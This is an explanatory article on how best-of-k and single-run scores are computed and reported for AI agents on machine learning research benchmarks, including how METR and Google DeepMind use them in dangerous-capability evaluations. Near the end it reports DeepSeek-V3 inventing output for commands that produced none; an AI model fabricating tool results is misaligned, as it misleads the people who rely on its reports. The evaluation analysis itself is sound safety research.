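# Best-of-k and single-run scores for AI agents on machine learning research tasks

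## What a best-of-k score is and what a single-run score is

Best-of-k and single-run scores are two ways to report how well an AI agent does at a task when its results vary between tries. The best-of-k score is the highest score among k independent tries. The single-run score is the score from one try, and evaluators usually report it as a mean or median over many tries. On machine learning research tasks, the best-of-k score can be twice the single-run score or more, so a reader who doesn't know which one a report gives can badly misjudge the agent.

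An agent here means a language model together with its scaffold, the program that lets the model run code, use tools and keep working. A run, or attempt, is one try by an agent at a task, started fresh with no memory of other tries.

### What the tasks look like

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is a typical machine learning optimisation task. The nonprofit METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, used it to compare agents with human programmers. Contestants get eight Nvidia H100 processors and must reduce the model's loss (its error in predicting text) to 3.28 on text held back from training. They can change the rest of the training recipe. The score is the training time, which contestants cut from about 45 minutes to under 2 between May 2024 and April 2026. METR's agents started from the 78th record-holding program, which trains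 the model in 85.56 seconds. Each agent had five days to make it faster and could spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use.

Each task has a starting program, a scoring function and a limit. Benchmarks also need a common scale, because a score in seconds on one task can't be averaged with an accuracy on another. On RE-Bench, a set of seven research tasks that METR designed, the starting program scores 0 and a solution that a human expert wrote over much longer than eight hours scores 1. An agent scores above 1 if its program beats the expert's solution. Human experts averaged 0.64 after eight hours, according to METR's *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*.

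Other scales have a different zero point. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five published papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. It divides the agent's score by the removed method's score. On one task, the strongest older method has an accuracy of 86.75 and the removed method 88.01, so an agent that only re-ran the older method would score about 0.99. On a scale like RE-Bench's, with that older method as the starting program, the same result would score 0.

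The true score is the result on the measure that matters, such as performance on a hidden test set, and the agent often can't see it. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) shows agents only validation scores, which come from a separate set of data. After 100 experiments, the benchmark software takes the program with the best validation score and tests it once on data the agent never saw. In *MLE-bench* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), agents get 24 hours for each of 75 old contests from the data science site Kaggle. They can use a server to check whether a submission has a valid format, but not how well it scores.

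### Why two runs of the same agent differ

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then usually draws one at random. In a chatbot, a different draw produces a slightly different sentence. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that in an agent, the text becomes a command, and the command's output becomes part of the material from which the model writes its next command. A small difference can therefore grow. Randomness also comes from outside the model, and fixing the random seed doesn't remove it. Web pages change, tools time out, and the company serving the model may process a request alongside different requests each time, which slightly changes the arithmetic.

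Setting the "temperature" to 0 should remove the sampling, because the software then always takes the most probable token. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found that it doesn't make runs repeatable. In their 60,000 runs of coding agents on a benchmark of 500 real software issues, the share of issues solved at temperature 0 still varied by several percentage points between repeats. In one pair of runs, where the task was to add a feature to the web framework Django, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens before one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run looked inside a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

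Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to amplify such differences. They did not test this, but it seems likely for machine learning research, where a run may last for hours and an early choice of method can take up most of that time.

### Five runs, three summaries

Suppose an agent makes five runs at a task scored on the RE-Bench scale, and the true scores, from worst to best, are 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1 (invented numbers). Two runs gained nothing over the starting program, two gained a little, and one beat the human expert.

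| Summary | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1 | What does a typical run achieve? |
| Mean | 0.28 | What do runs achieve on average, counting rare big successes in full? |
| Best of five | 1.1 | What is the best result to come out of five runs? |

All three are correct, but each gives a very different picture of the agent. The mean can mislead here because the best run raises it to 0.28, while the other four runs average 0.075. The median doesn't depend on how good the best run was, and would still be 0.1 if that run had scored 0.3 instead of 1.1. The best-of-five score depends only on the best run, so it would be 1.1 even if the other four had all scored 1.0. A user who mainly wants to avoid bad runs, such as the two worthless ones here, would find a low quantile more useful than any of these.

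Garikaparthi et al. and Zou et al. both call the best of several runs the agent's "ceiling". The term is slightly misleading because the best of fifty runs will usually beat the best of five, so a best-of-k score means little unless k is reported.

Real results can be about as lopsided as the invented ones. Garikaparthi and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, three times on each of their five tasks. Its normalised score averaged 0.39 over all runs and 0.76 over the best run on each task. On the task with the 86.75 baseline, mean accuracy was 30.75 and the best run reached 80.42. Only one of the 15 runs beat the older methods that the agent had been given. That run, on a task about explaining predictions from time series, also beat the published method, scoring 0.589 against 0.463. Part of the spread comes from runs that gave no valid result, as two of the three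 did on a materials science task. The reported mean for that task, 13.95, is exactly a third of the best score, 41.85, which is consistent with counting the failures as zeros.

The spread in FML-bench is much smaller. Its top agent averaged 0.193 over three runs per task and 0.245 on the best of three. A failed experiment uses one of the agent's 100 steps, and a run that ends below the baseline counts as 0, so very bad runs lower the mean less. The gap between best-of-k and the mean therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the agent.

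Ranking agents by their mean score instead of their best run can also change which one comes first. *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of seven machine learning tasks, ran each agent five times per task. On the graph learning task, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 had the best mean, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best single run.

### Tasks scored pass or fail

When a run can only succeed or fail, the counterpart of best-of-k is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^k (read "pass hat k"), is the probability that all k runs succeed. When k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer service agents, introduced pass^k because a shop wants its agent to handle every customer correctly.

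With n recorded runs of which c succeeded, the standard estimates are

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction in the formula for pass@k is the share of those groups that contain no success. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, this is valid only if earlier attempts leave nothing behind that affects later ones, which is why the definition of a run requires a fresh start.

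Applying this to the five runs requires a pass mark, and the choice of mark greatly affects the scores. If success means matching the human expert (a score of at least 1), one run in five succeeds, so pass@1 is 0.2, pass@2 is 1 − 6/10 = 0.4, and pass^2 is 0. If success means any improvement on the starting program, three runs succeed, so pass@1 is 0.6, pass@2 is 0.9, and pass^2 is 0.3.

With the higher mark, pass@5 is 1 because the only group of five recorded runs includes the successful one. Five new runs could still all fail. If the agent's real chance of success is one in five per run, this happens about a third of the time (0.8 to the fifth power is 0.33). *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) distinguishes groups of recorded runs from the future attempts that the estimate is about.

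One of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. So on more than a third of the tasks, the agent could succeed at least once in five tries but could not be relied on to succeed every time. OpenAI's o1-preview, the strongest model tested on MLE-bench in 2024, won a medal in 16.9% of contests with one attempt and in 34.1% with eight.

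### Someone has to know which run was best

A user who pays for five runs gets five programs, and in the example one of them scores 1.1. The user benefits from that program only if someone can identify it. A best-of-k score is the score of the best program, whether or not anyone can identify it.

Oracle selection chooses the run with the highest true score, which only the evaluator can see. Self-selection chooses a run by a signal the agent has, such as its own validation score. The selection gap is the true score under oracle selection minus the true score under self-selection. If the 0.2 run in the example has the highest validation score, the user gets 0.2 and the selection gap is 0.9. A user with no signal can only pick at random, which yields the single-run mean of 0.28 on average, so the four extra runs don't raise the expected score. Most real cases fall between random choice and oracle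 selection.

Two scores with the same label can differ in whether the best result is chosen using information hidden from the agent. Zou and colleagues take the best of three by the hidden test result, which is oracle selection. MLE-bench's pass@8 also uses oracle selection, because it counts a contest as won if any of the eight submissions would have earned a medal, and the agent never learns which. ResearchGym lets the agent run the grading program while it works, so its best-of-3 score is closer to what a user could actually get.

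RE-Bench's Scaling Law Experiment task hides the score from the agent, and two evaluators handled it differently. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) uses the maximum over runs for the other tasks but the mean for this one, because an agent that can't see its scores can't pick its best run. METR left the task out when it scored DeepSeek-V3 by best-of-k, reasoning that models often do well on it by luck and that best-of-k rewards luck.

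A visible score helps less if it is noisy. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, training time varies slightly even for the same program, so an agent that tries hundreds of variants will sooner or later record a fast time by chance. The best times logged by GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 improved steadily, but when METR re-ran their final programs, neither was faster than the starting program. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still showed gains when re-run, of roughly 1% and 1.5% respectively. These agents were picking among programs within one run, but picking among runs by a noisy score has the same problem.

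### Why evaluators of dangerous capabilities want both figures

Much of the interest in these tasks comes from people trying to find out whether AI could automate AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels" for machine learning research and development, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. A model reaches one of these levels if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost. The dangers listed in the Gemini 3 Pro report include AI progress too fast for human oversight and a concentration of economic power.

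For this purpose, a low single-run score is not very reassuring, because most of the report's threat models for machine learning research involve well-resourced actors, who can afford many runs and may need only one to succeed. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity evaluators likewise make between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and count it as solved if at least one succeeds. But a best-of-k score isn't a safe upper limit on a model's capability. METR notes that nobody can prove that a better scaffold wouldn't draw out more capability, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* adds that pass@k does not bound what a model could achieve after further training.

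The case for the single-run score is that research may depend on reliability, a possibility METR raises in its DeepSeek-V3 report. DeepSeek-V3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take human experts about 30 minutes, but no model in the comparison could reach an 80% success rate on tasks longer than 20 minutes. Even 80% is not high for work in which each step builds on the last. An agent that gets each of ten such steps right 80% of the time, with nobody catching its mistakes, completes all ten correctly about one time in nine.

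## How to compute a best-of-k score from a set of runs

The simplest way to get a best-of-2 score is to run the agent twice and keep the better result, but another two runs could give a very different score. An evaluator who can do more runs should record n of them, with n well above k, then find the best result in each possible group of k runs and average those results.

### Averaging over every group

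For tasks scored pass or fail, the pass@k formula given earlier already does this. For continuous scores, sort the n scores from lowest to highest and call them $x_1$ to $x_n$. Each score gets a weight equal to the share of groups in which it is the highest:

$$\text{best-of-}k = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \frac{\binom{i-1}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}\, x_i$$

*ProofOptimizer* (2025), a paper on training language models to shorten mathematical proofs, derives these weights by counting. If the i-th score is the highest in its group, the other k − 1 members must come from the i − 1 scores below it, and there are $\binom{i-1}{k-1}$ ways to choose them. When every score is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to pass@k.

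The five invented runs scored 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.1, and they form ten pairs. The 1.1 run is the better member of four pairs, the 0.2 run of three and the 0.1 run of two. The last pair consists of the two zeros. So

$$\text{best-of-}2 = \frac{4(1.1) + 3(0.2) + 2(0.1) + 1(0)}{10} = 0.52$$

This is nearly twice the single-run mean of 0.28, and the top run contributes 0.44 of it. The top run's weight is always k/n, here 40%. At k = 1 all runs count equally and the formula gives the mean, while at k = n only the top run counts.

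Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, prove that both formulas are unbiased, meaning that they give the right answer on average over many repeats of the whole evaluation. They also prove that no unbiased estimate of pass@k exists when n is smaller than k. If a run succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which contains p to the power k, but the average of any estimate computed from n runs contains no power of p above n. For example, five runs can't give an unbiased estimate of pass@8.

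On some tasks a lower score is better, as with the training times in the NanoGPT speedrun. For these tasks, the evaluator can flip the sign of every score, apply the formula and flip the sign back. On a task where higher is better, the same steps give the expected worst of k runs, which is 0.04 for two runs in the example.

### The bootstrap

Many evaluators instead estimate best-of-k by simulation, using a method called the bootstrap. It treats the recorded runs as if they were all the runs the agent could make. A program draws k of them at random, records the highest score, and repeats this thousands of times. The average of the highest scores is the estimate, and their spread gives an interval around it. The program usually draws with replacement, so it can pick the same run more than once.

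If the evaluator only needs the average, simulating it is unnecessary. *Show Your Work* (2019), a paper on reporting machine learning experiments, gives an exact formula for the value that the simulation approaches. The weight on the i-th score becomes $(i/n)^k - ((i-1)/n)^k$. For the five runs, the two ways of drawing give:

| k | Best-of-k without replacement | Best-of-k with replacement |
|---|---|---|
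| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

Drawing with replacement gives lower values because drawing the same run again cannot raise the best score. Sixteen draws from 24 runs contain only about 12 different runs on average. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the with-replacement estimate is too low on average whenever k is above 1 and scores vary. In one of their simulations, with 25 runs and k between 20 and 25, it ranked the worse of two text classifiers higher. In tests for dangerous capabilities, an estimate that is too low makes an agent look safer than it is.

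The unbiased formula isn't clearly better, though. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased formula's results vary more from one set of runs to the next. In their simulations, the with-replacement estimate had a lower average squared error. They also compared two text classifiers using 15 to 30 training runs of each, and the unbiased formula picked the wrong one more often. But they set k equal to n in that comparison, so the unbiased estimate was the single highest score. When k is small relative to n, the two methods nearly agree. When k is close to n, the with-replacement estimate is biased and the unbiased one is very noisy, so a reliable estimate requires more runs.

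### What a k close to n does to the confidence interval

Suppose an evaluator has 24 runs of one task and wants a best-of-16 score, as Google DeepMind did for Gemini 3 Pro. If the evaluator draws 16 runs with replacement, the best of the 24 sets the score in about 49% of samples, because the chance of missing it 16 times in a row is (23/24)^16, or 51%. Drawing without replacement raises that share to 16/24, or 67%.

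A common way to get a 95% interval is to cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the simulated maxima. When runs are drawn with replacement, roughly the upper half of those maxima equal the top run's score. The upper end of the interval is therefore that score, even if a 25th run might have beaten it. The lower end is the fifth-best score, so the interval spans the top five runs and doesn't depend on the exact scores of the other 19.

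The bootstrap can understate or overstate the chance of finding a rare, much better solution. Suppose an agent has a 5% chance per run of finding one. There is a 29% chance that none of the 24 runs finds it, and the interval then excludes it, even though 16 new runs would find it 56% of the time. Now suppose the chance is only 1%, but one of the 24 runs does find it. The bootstrap treats that run as a 1-in-24 event and includes it in 49% of samples, although 16 new runs would find such a solution only 15% of the time.

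This interval shows how much a best-of-16 result would vary if the agent could produce only the 24 recorded runs. It leaves out the uncertainty from having only 24 runs. To include that uncertainty, an evaluator can draw 24 runs with replacement from the recorded ones, compute the best-of-16 estimate for that set, and repeat.

Even this fails when k is large. Tang and colleagues tested it using distributions fitted to real results from tuning neural networks, so they knew the true value. With 50 runs, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by k = 20. Their scores came from text classifiers, but I don't expect agents' scores to behave better, because rare big successes make the maximum harder to estimate.

 

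*CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) proves by example that the bootstrap can fail for a maximum. When n scores are drawn with replacement from a large set of n, the new maximum equals the original about 63% of the time. In the proof's example, the true maximum varies smoothly across fresh sets of scores, so no single value recurs that often. The bootstrap does work for a maximum if each sample is a small enough fraction of the recorded scores, a remedy that *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018) traces to work from 1986. For best-of-2 from 24 runs, the top run supplies the maximum in only 8% of samples.

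### MLE-bench's repeated attempts

The 2024 MLE-bench experiment is a useful example because it had many runs per task. Chan and colleagues ran o1-preview 16 times on each of the 75 Kaggle contests. They used the AIDE scaffold, which is built for such contests and keeps prompting the model to improve its program until time runs out. A run succeeded if its submission would have earned at least a bronze medal, which requires finishing in the top 10% of the largest contests or the top 40% of the smallest. One pass over all 75 contests used 1,800 hours of GPU time, so 16 passes used 28,800.

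MLE-bench computed pass@k separately for each contest and then averaged over contests, which gave the medal rates mentioned earlier, 16.9% at pass@1 and 34.1% at pass@8. The order of these steps matters a lot, because averaging first would amount to giving o1-preview the same 16.9% chance in every contest. Eight attempts would then win a medal in 1 − 0.831^8, or about 77%, of contests. The actual figure was less than half that, so the successes must have been concentrated in some of the contests.

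Difficulty ratings explain only a little of this. On Chan and colleagues' leaderboard, o1-preview with AIDE wins medals in 35.9% of attempts at low-difficulty contests, 8.5% at medium and 11.7% at high. If all contests with the same rating had had the same odds of a medal, pass@8 would still have been about 67%. The odds must therefore have varied widely between contests with the same rating.

The two published averages fit two different patterns equally well. The agent could win about half the time in a third of the contests and never in the rest, or it could always win in 14% of contests and have a 3% chance in each of the others. Going from eight attempts to 16 would add almost nothing to the medal rate in the first case, but would raise it to about 49% in the second. Distinguishing the two cases requires the results for each contest, which is a good reason to publish them.

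### Where MLE-bench scores stand now

Agents have improved a lot on this benchmark. The leaderboard asks for at least three runs per contest and reports their mean, so its figures are single-run scores. By February 2026, the best entries without known use of leaked test labels won medals in an average of 61.3% of contests. In November, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported medals in 70.7% of contests with the standard 24 hours, equal to the best earlier result it lists, and in 76.0% with 48 hours.

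Those last two figures come from one run per contest at each time limit. *Praxist* (2026) also uses one run per contest and, partly for this reason, does not compare its results with the leaderboard's averages. That seems a bit too cautious, since one run per contest estimates the same quantity as a mean of three, with more noise. But the noise is not negligible. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from a team at Huawei, reports a mean of 70.2% over three runs with a standard error of 1.2 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points for a single pass over the contests. If Pro² Agent varies as much, two passes would typically differ by 2 or 3 points by chance. Its 5.3-point gain from the extra day is probably real, but one more pass at each limit would provide much stronger evidence.

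Medals can be concentrated in a few contests. In *MLE-World* (2026), which compares ways of choosing what an agent should try next, 17 of the 31 gold medals came from one contest, and nine contests yielded no medals of any kind.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is setting k too close to the number of runs, n, because runs are expensive and the formula still returns a number. Chan and colleagues plotted pass@k only up to k = n/2. That limit is sensible for a pass-or-fail score averaged over 75 contests, where errors on individual contests partly cancel. It is rather high for a continuous score on a handful of tasks, because the top run still has half the weight at k = n/2. Reducing that weight to 10% for a best-of-16 score would take 160 runs per task.

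A related mistake is to report the best of however many runs happened to finish. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, pointed out that this rewards whoever runs the most experiments. If scores are normally distributed, the best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54. They proposed converting every result to the same k.

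Dropping failed runs inflates both kinds of score. On MLE-bench, 82.8% of o1-preview's runs produced a valid submission, compared with 54.9% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the same scaffold. Chan and colleagues counted the rest as failures. Had they dropped these runs, o1-preview's medal rate would have risen from 16.9% to 20.4% and GPT-4o's from 8.7% to 15.8%, so the less reliable model would have gained about twice as many percentage points. In the five-run example, leaving out the two zeros would raise best-of-2 from 0.52 to 0.80. Repeating a run is fair if the evaluator's own equipment caused the crash, but the evaluator should set the rule for this before seeing any scores.

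Comparing one agent's best-of-k score with another's mean favours the first agent even if the two are identical. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) includes a proof that the expected best of two or more scores exceeds the expected single score whenever scores vary. On MLE-bench, for example, an agent based on GPT-5 averaged 35.1% on the leaderboard, close to o1-preview's 34.1% at pass@8. With one attempt each, the GPT-5 agent won about twice as many medals.

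## How RE-Bench comparisons turn a time budget into attempts

An agent with 32 hours for a task can spend them on one long run or on many short ones. On RE-Bench, METR and Google DeepMind both chose many short runs and reported the best result. If the time budget is T hours and each run lasts L hours, the agent gets k = T/L attempts, so for a fixed budget, choosing the run length also sets k.

### METR's half-hour runs

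In early 2025, METR tested DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with openly available weights, on six of the seven RE-Bench tasks. Each run lasted 30 minutes. To score a one-hour budget, METR launched two runs on a task and kept the better result. It launched four runs for a two-hour budget, eight for a four-hour budget, and so on.

METR settled on 30 minutes after a little experimentation and a look at how other models did with other lengths. OpenAI's o1 worked in two-hour runs, as Gemini 3 Pro later did in Google DeepMind's tests. The human experts in the comparison worked for eight hours. The same budget therefore means very different numbers of attempts:

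| Competitor | Length of one run | Runs in 8 hours | Runs in 32 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30 minutes | 16 | 64 |
| o1 | 2 hours | 4 | 16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 hours | 4 | 16 |
| Human expert | 8 hours | 1 | 4 |

With eight hours per task, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as an expert at the 24th percentile. With 16 hours, it roughly matched o1 with one hour. The second result compares DeepSeek-V3's best score from 32 short runs with, presumably, the score o1 had reached halfway through a run, so it doesn't show that o1 is sixteen times as fast.

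METR also found that DeepSeek-V3's score rose with the budget. Apart from noise, the score couldn't have fallen, because the expected best of k runs never decreases as k grows. No run lasted longer than 30 minutes, so the rise reflects how much the runs varied, not whether the agent could make good use of a longer run.

It is also unclear how many runs these scores are based on. METR states that it ran DeepSeek-V3 five times on each task. Five half-hour runs total two and a half hours, but a 16-hour score needs 32 runs, and METR doesn't explain where the other 27 came from. Perhaps it made only five runs and drew from them with replacement. The score would then come from the best of the five in 83% of samples at four hours and 99.9% at 16 hours. That would make the 16-hour figure effectively a best-of-five score, which is probably lower than the best of 32 separate runs would be.

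METR may instead have repeated the whole procedure five times, which would take 160 runs per task at the 16-hour budget and give a much more reliable estimate. The statement that METR "launched" a set of runs for each budget fits this reading better. But the report uses similar wording about its other tasks, where running a model five times means five single runs.

The number of runs matters because some of the gaps between models were small. The report's summary places DeepSeek-V3 level with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and very slightly above OpenAI's GPT-4o, while its results section places it below both. The summary refers to an eight-hour budget, so the order may depend on the budget, but with so few runs it could also change by chance. This discrepancy doesn't affect the larger finding that DeepSeek-V3 was far behind o1.

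### Simulating 32 hours of human work

METR collected 71 eight-hour runs from 61 human experts. It recruited them through its staff's professional networks, from applicants for its research jobs, and from graduate students, and matched them to tasks in their own areas. They worked in nearly the same computing environment as the agents and could use language models.

METR recorded each expert's score after two hours and after eight. No expert worked for 16 or 32 hours, so METR simulated 16 hours by taking the better of two different experts' eight-hour results, and 32 hours by taking the best of four.

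One expert working for 32 hours might do better or worse than the best of four experts working eight hours each. By the second day, the single expert would know the task well and could build on the first day's program, whereas each of the four started from nothing. But a single expert can get stuck on a poor idea, and four people are likely to have more than one idea. An expert who knew from the start that they had 32 hours might also attempt something that would be foolish to try in eight. METR acknowledges that its simulated scores might not show what people could do with more time.

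The four experts also differ in skill, so their best result partly reflects picking the most skilled person, whereas an agent's 16 runs all come from the same model. The best result from several different models would be a closer counterpart to the best of four experts.

The human figures are noisy too. The 71 human runs average about ten per task across the seven tasks. In a best-of-four estimate from ten runs, the top run has 40% of the weight, so one unusually good run can noticeably raise the 32-hour human score on a task.

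The simulation also affects how much experts and agents gain from a larger time budget. Suppose that single-run scores for both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 (an invented figure). Raising the budget from eight hours to 32 takes the experts from one run to the best of four, which adds 0.41 to their expected score. An agent with two-hour runs goes from the best of four to the best of 16 and gains 0.29. An agent with half-hour runs goes from the best of 16 to the best of 64 and gains 0.23.

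The first few extra attempts raise the maximum most, and agents have already made these by the eight-hour mark. So a chart could show people gaining more than agents from extra time even if no person or agent worked longer on any single attempt. Agents' actual scores are more skewed than a normal distribution, with rare big successes, which could reduce or reverse this effect. Still, a human advantage that appears only beyond eight hours is weak evidence that people are better at long projects.

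### Google DeepMind's 16 attempts

When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it gave the agent 32 hours per task, split into 16 two-hour attempts. DeepMind used five of the seven tasks and left out two that need internet access, fine-tuning the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions and building a scaffold for programming contests.

The evaluators made 24 runs of each task, or 48 hours of agent work, and used the bootstrap to estimate the best-of-16 score and its 95% confidence interval. This is better than estimating a best-of-32 score from five runs, because there are more runs than k, but 24 runs are still few when k is 16.

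METR's and Google DeepMind's scores can't be compared directly. METR left out one task and Google DeepMind two others, so only four tasks appear in both evaluations. Google DeepMind also used METR's basic "Modular" scaffold with minimal changes, while METR used AIDE for DeepSeek-V3. METR had found in separate tests of general autonomy that Modular works well for most leading models but didn't bring out what DeepSeek-V3 could do.

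Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04 on this benchmark, according to the model card for its successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The expert's reference solution scores 1, so the agent's best runs were slightly better than it on average across the tasks. The fairer human comparison is the score for a 32-hour budget, which is the best of four people's results and is higher than the experts' average of 0.64, the score one person typically achieved in eight hours.

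Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro was still substantially below its alert threshold, the score at which the company would begin to suspect that a model is close to a critical capability level. It argued that RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what AI researchers do, so a model that scores low on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. This argument is sound for low scores but harder to apply to a best-of-16 average above 1. When a score is that high, evaluators need some other reason to think that the model can't do the rest of AI research.

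### What later Gemini reports give

The successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 1.27 in February 2026, also below the threshold. On Optimise LLM Foundry, where the agent has to speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model, it cut the running time from 300 seconds to 47. The human reference solution takes 94 seconds.

This is double the speed, though Google DeepMind describes it as double the human baseline score. The two are not the same on a scale where the starting program scores 0 and the reference solution scores 1. A time of 47 seconds would score 1.23 if the scale is linear in seconds, or 1.60 if it uses the logarithm of the time. Such choices can greatly affect an average over five tasks, particularly when one task has a score far above 1.

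The card doesn't explain how the evaluators combined the agent's attempts. It also leaves out the number of attempts, which is a serious omission for a best-of-k score. It refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro report for more details, so the procedure was probably the same, with 16 two-hour attempts. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, the blogger thezvi complained that the company had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary.

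Some later cards have no RE-Bench score. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026), published in May, relies on the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the grounds that the new model isn't meaningfully more capable in the areas that matter for safety. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), published in August, says that the model can complete individual coding tasks but can't link them into a whole research project without human help.

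Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) includes what it calls a holistic assessment of the risks from automated machine learning research. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, but found that AI is automating some components while humans remain involved. A best-of-k score on a handful of tasks could not establish either finding, because both are about research as a whole.

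### The task with a hidden score

The agent can't see its score on the Scaling Law Experiment. (A scaling law is a formula relating a model's performance to its size and amount of training.) METR dropped this task, while Google DeepMind averaged the runs. METR noted that models that get lucky with their numbers on this task wouldn't have thought to try different ones on their own.

If one attempt in ten is excellent, a set of 16 will include at least one excellent attempt 81% of the time, but a user who picks from the set at random will get an excellent one only 10% of the time.

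Dropping the task avoids this problem but loses information about a useful skill. Researchers often have to choose without feedback, for example when they set up a training run that is too expensive to repeat. Google DeepMind's solution seems better in that it keeps the task, but the overall average then mixes a best-of-16 score on four tasks with a single-run mean on the fifth. On the fifth task, a 32-hour budget has the same expected score as a two-hour one.

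The choice affected what the evaluation could find. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro performed much like the earlier Gemini 2.5 models except on two tasks, Optimise LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, where its score roughly doubled. Under METR's rule, one of the two improvements would not have appeared in the results. Because the score was a mean, the improvement can't be the result of picking one lucky run out of 16.

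The mean may be a little harsh, though, because a user with 16 answers and no scores doesn't have to choose one at random. If the answers consist of numbers, the user could take the median of each number across the answers. The median would usually be closer to the right value than a single guess, as long as the guesses don't all err in the same direction. A fairer score for a 32-hour budget would let the agent see all 16 answers and submit one.

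If human experts couldn't see their scores on this task either, picking the best of four experts also rewards luck. Google DeepMind took its human results from the original RE-Bench study, and its report doesn't state whether the human score for this task is a mean or a maximum.

### Equal hours, unequal waits and bills

A time budget adds up the hours of all runs, but the runs can happen at the same time. With enough hardware, all 16 two-hour attempts could finish in two hours, and DeepSeek-V3's 32 half-hour runs could finish in 30 minutes. Four experts working side by side would need eight hours. A comparison at equal total hours therefore understates what agents offer a company that wants results quickly.

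How much an agent can do in an hour also depends on how fast its model runs. METR tested DeepSeek-V3 through an outside hosting service, Fireworks, to keep the test tasks out of DeepSeek's training data, and the service's speed varied during the tests. METR warns that this affects the scores, because a model that produces text faster can try more things in its 30 minutes. The same model could therefore rank higher or lower on different servers.

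The bigger problem is that neither METR's report nor Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 3 Pro gives the cost of an agent's hour or an expert's, even though comparable cost is part of Google DeepMind's own threshold for automated research. If an expert's hour cost five times as much as an agent's, the price of 32 expert hours would pay for 80 two-hour attempts, not 16. If an agent's hour cost more than an expert's, the same money would pay for fewer than 16.

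The Gemini 3.1 Pro results show that this correction matters. The score of 1.27 comes from the model's Deep Think mode, which uses more compute on each answer. In the cybersecurity tests on the same model card, Google DeepMind found that Deep Think did considerably worse than the ordinary mode after accounting for the cost of running the model. The card mentions no such adjustment for RE-Bench. Some of the rise from 1.04 to 1.27 may therefore come from using more compute per hour, but the card doesn't give enough information to tell how much.

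Setting the budget in money would solve part of this. METR's later NanoGPT experiment, for example, capped each agent's spending as well as its time. But prices change quickly, so an evaluator would need to publish the number of attempts and the hours and cost of each run. Readers could then recompute the comparison at current prices.

### When restarts beat a longer run

Splitting a budget helps if a fresh start is more likely to succeed than further work on the current attempt. For a task scored pass or fail, let p(L) be the chance that a run of L hours succeeds. The chance of at least one success within the budget is

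$$1 - (1 - p(L))^{T/L}$$

Suppose p is 10% for a half-hour run, 25% for two hours and 40% for eight (invented numbers again). With a budget of eight hours, one long run succeeds 40% of the time, the best of four two-hour runs 68%, and the best of 16 half-hour runs 81%. A longer run is more likely to succeed, but not by enough to make up for having fewer attempts. If the task takes at least an hour, however, p is zero for half-hour runs, and doing more of them won't help.

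DeepSeek-V3's behaviour suggests why short runs suited it. METR saw it take the same action over and over, invent output for commands that had produced none, and misread its own score log because it couldn't reliably compare two decimals. An agent making these mistakes gains little from another seven hours. Restarting it clears the mistakes from its context, and the evaluator doesn't have to build a memory system or a way for agents to coordinate. For early agents, a single 16-hour run would probably have understated the model's ability.

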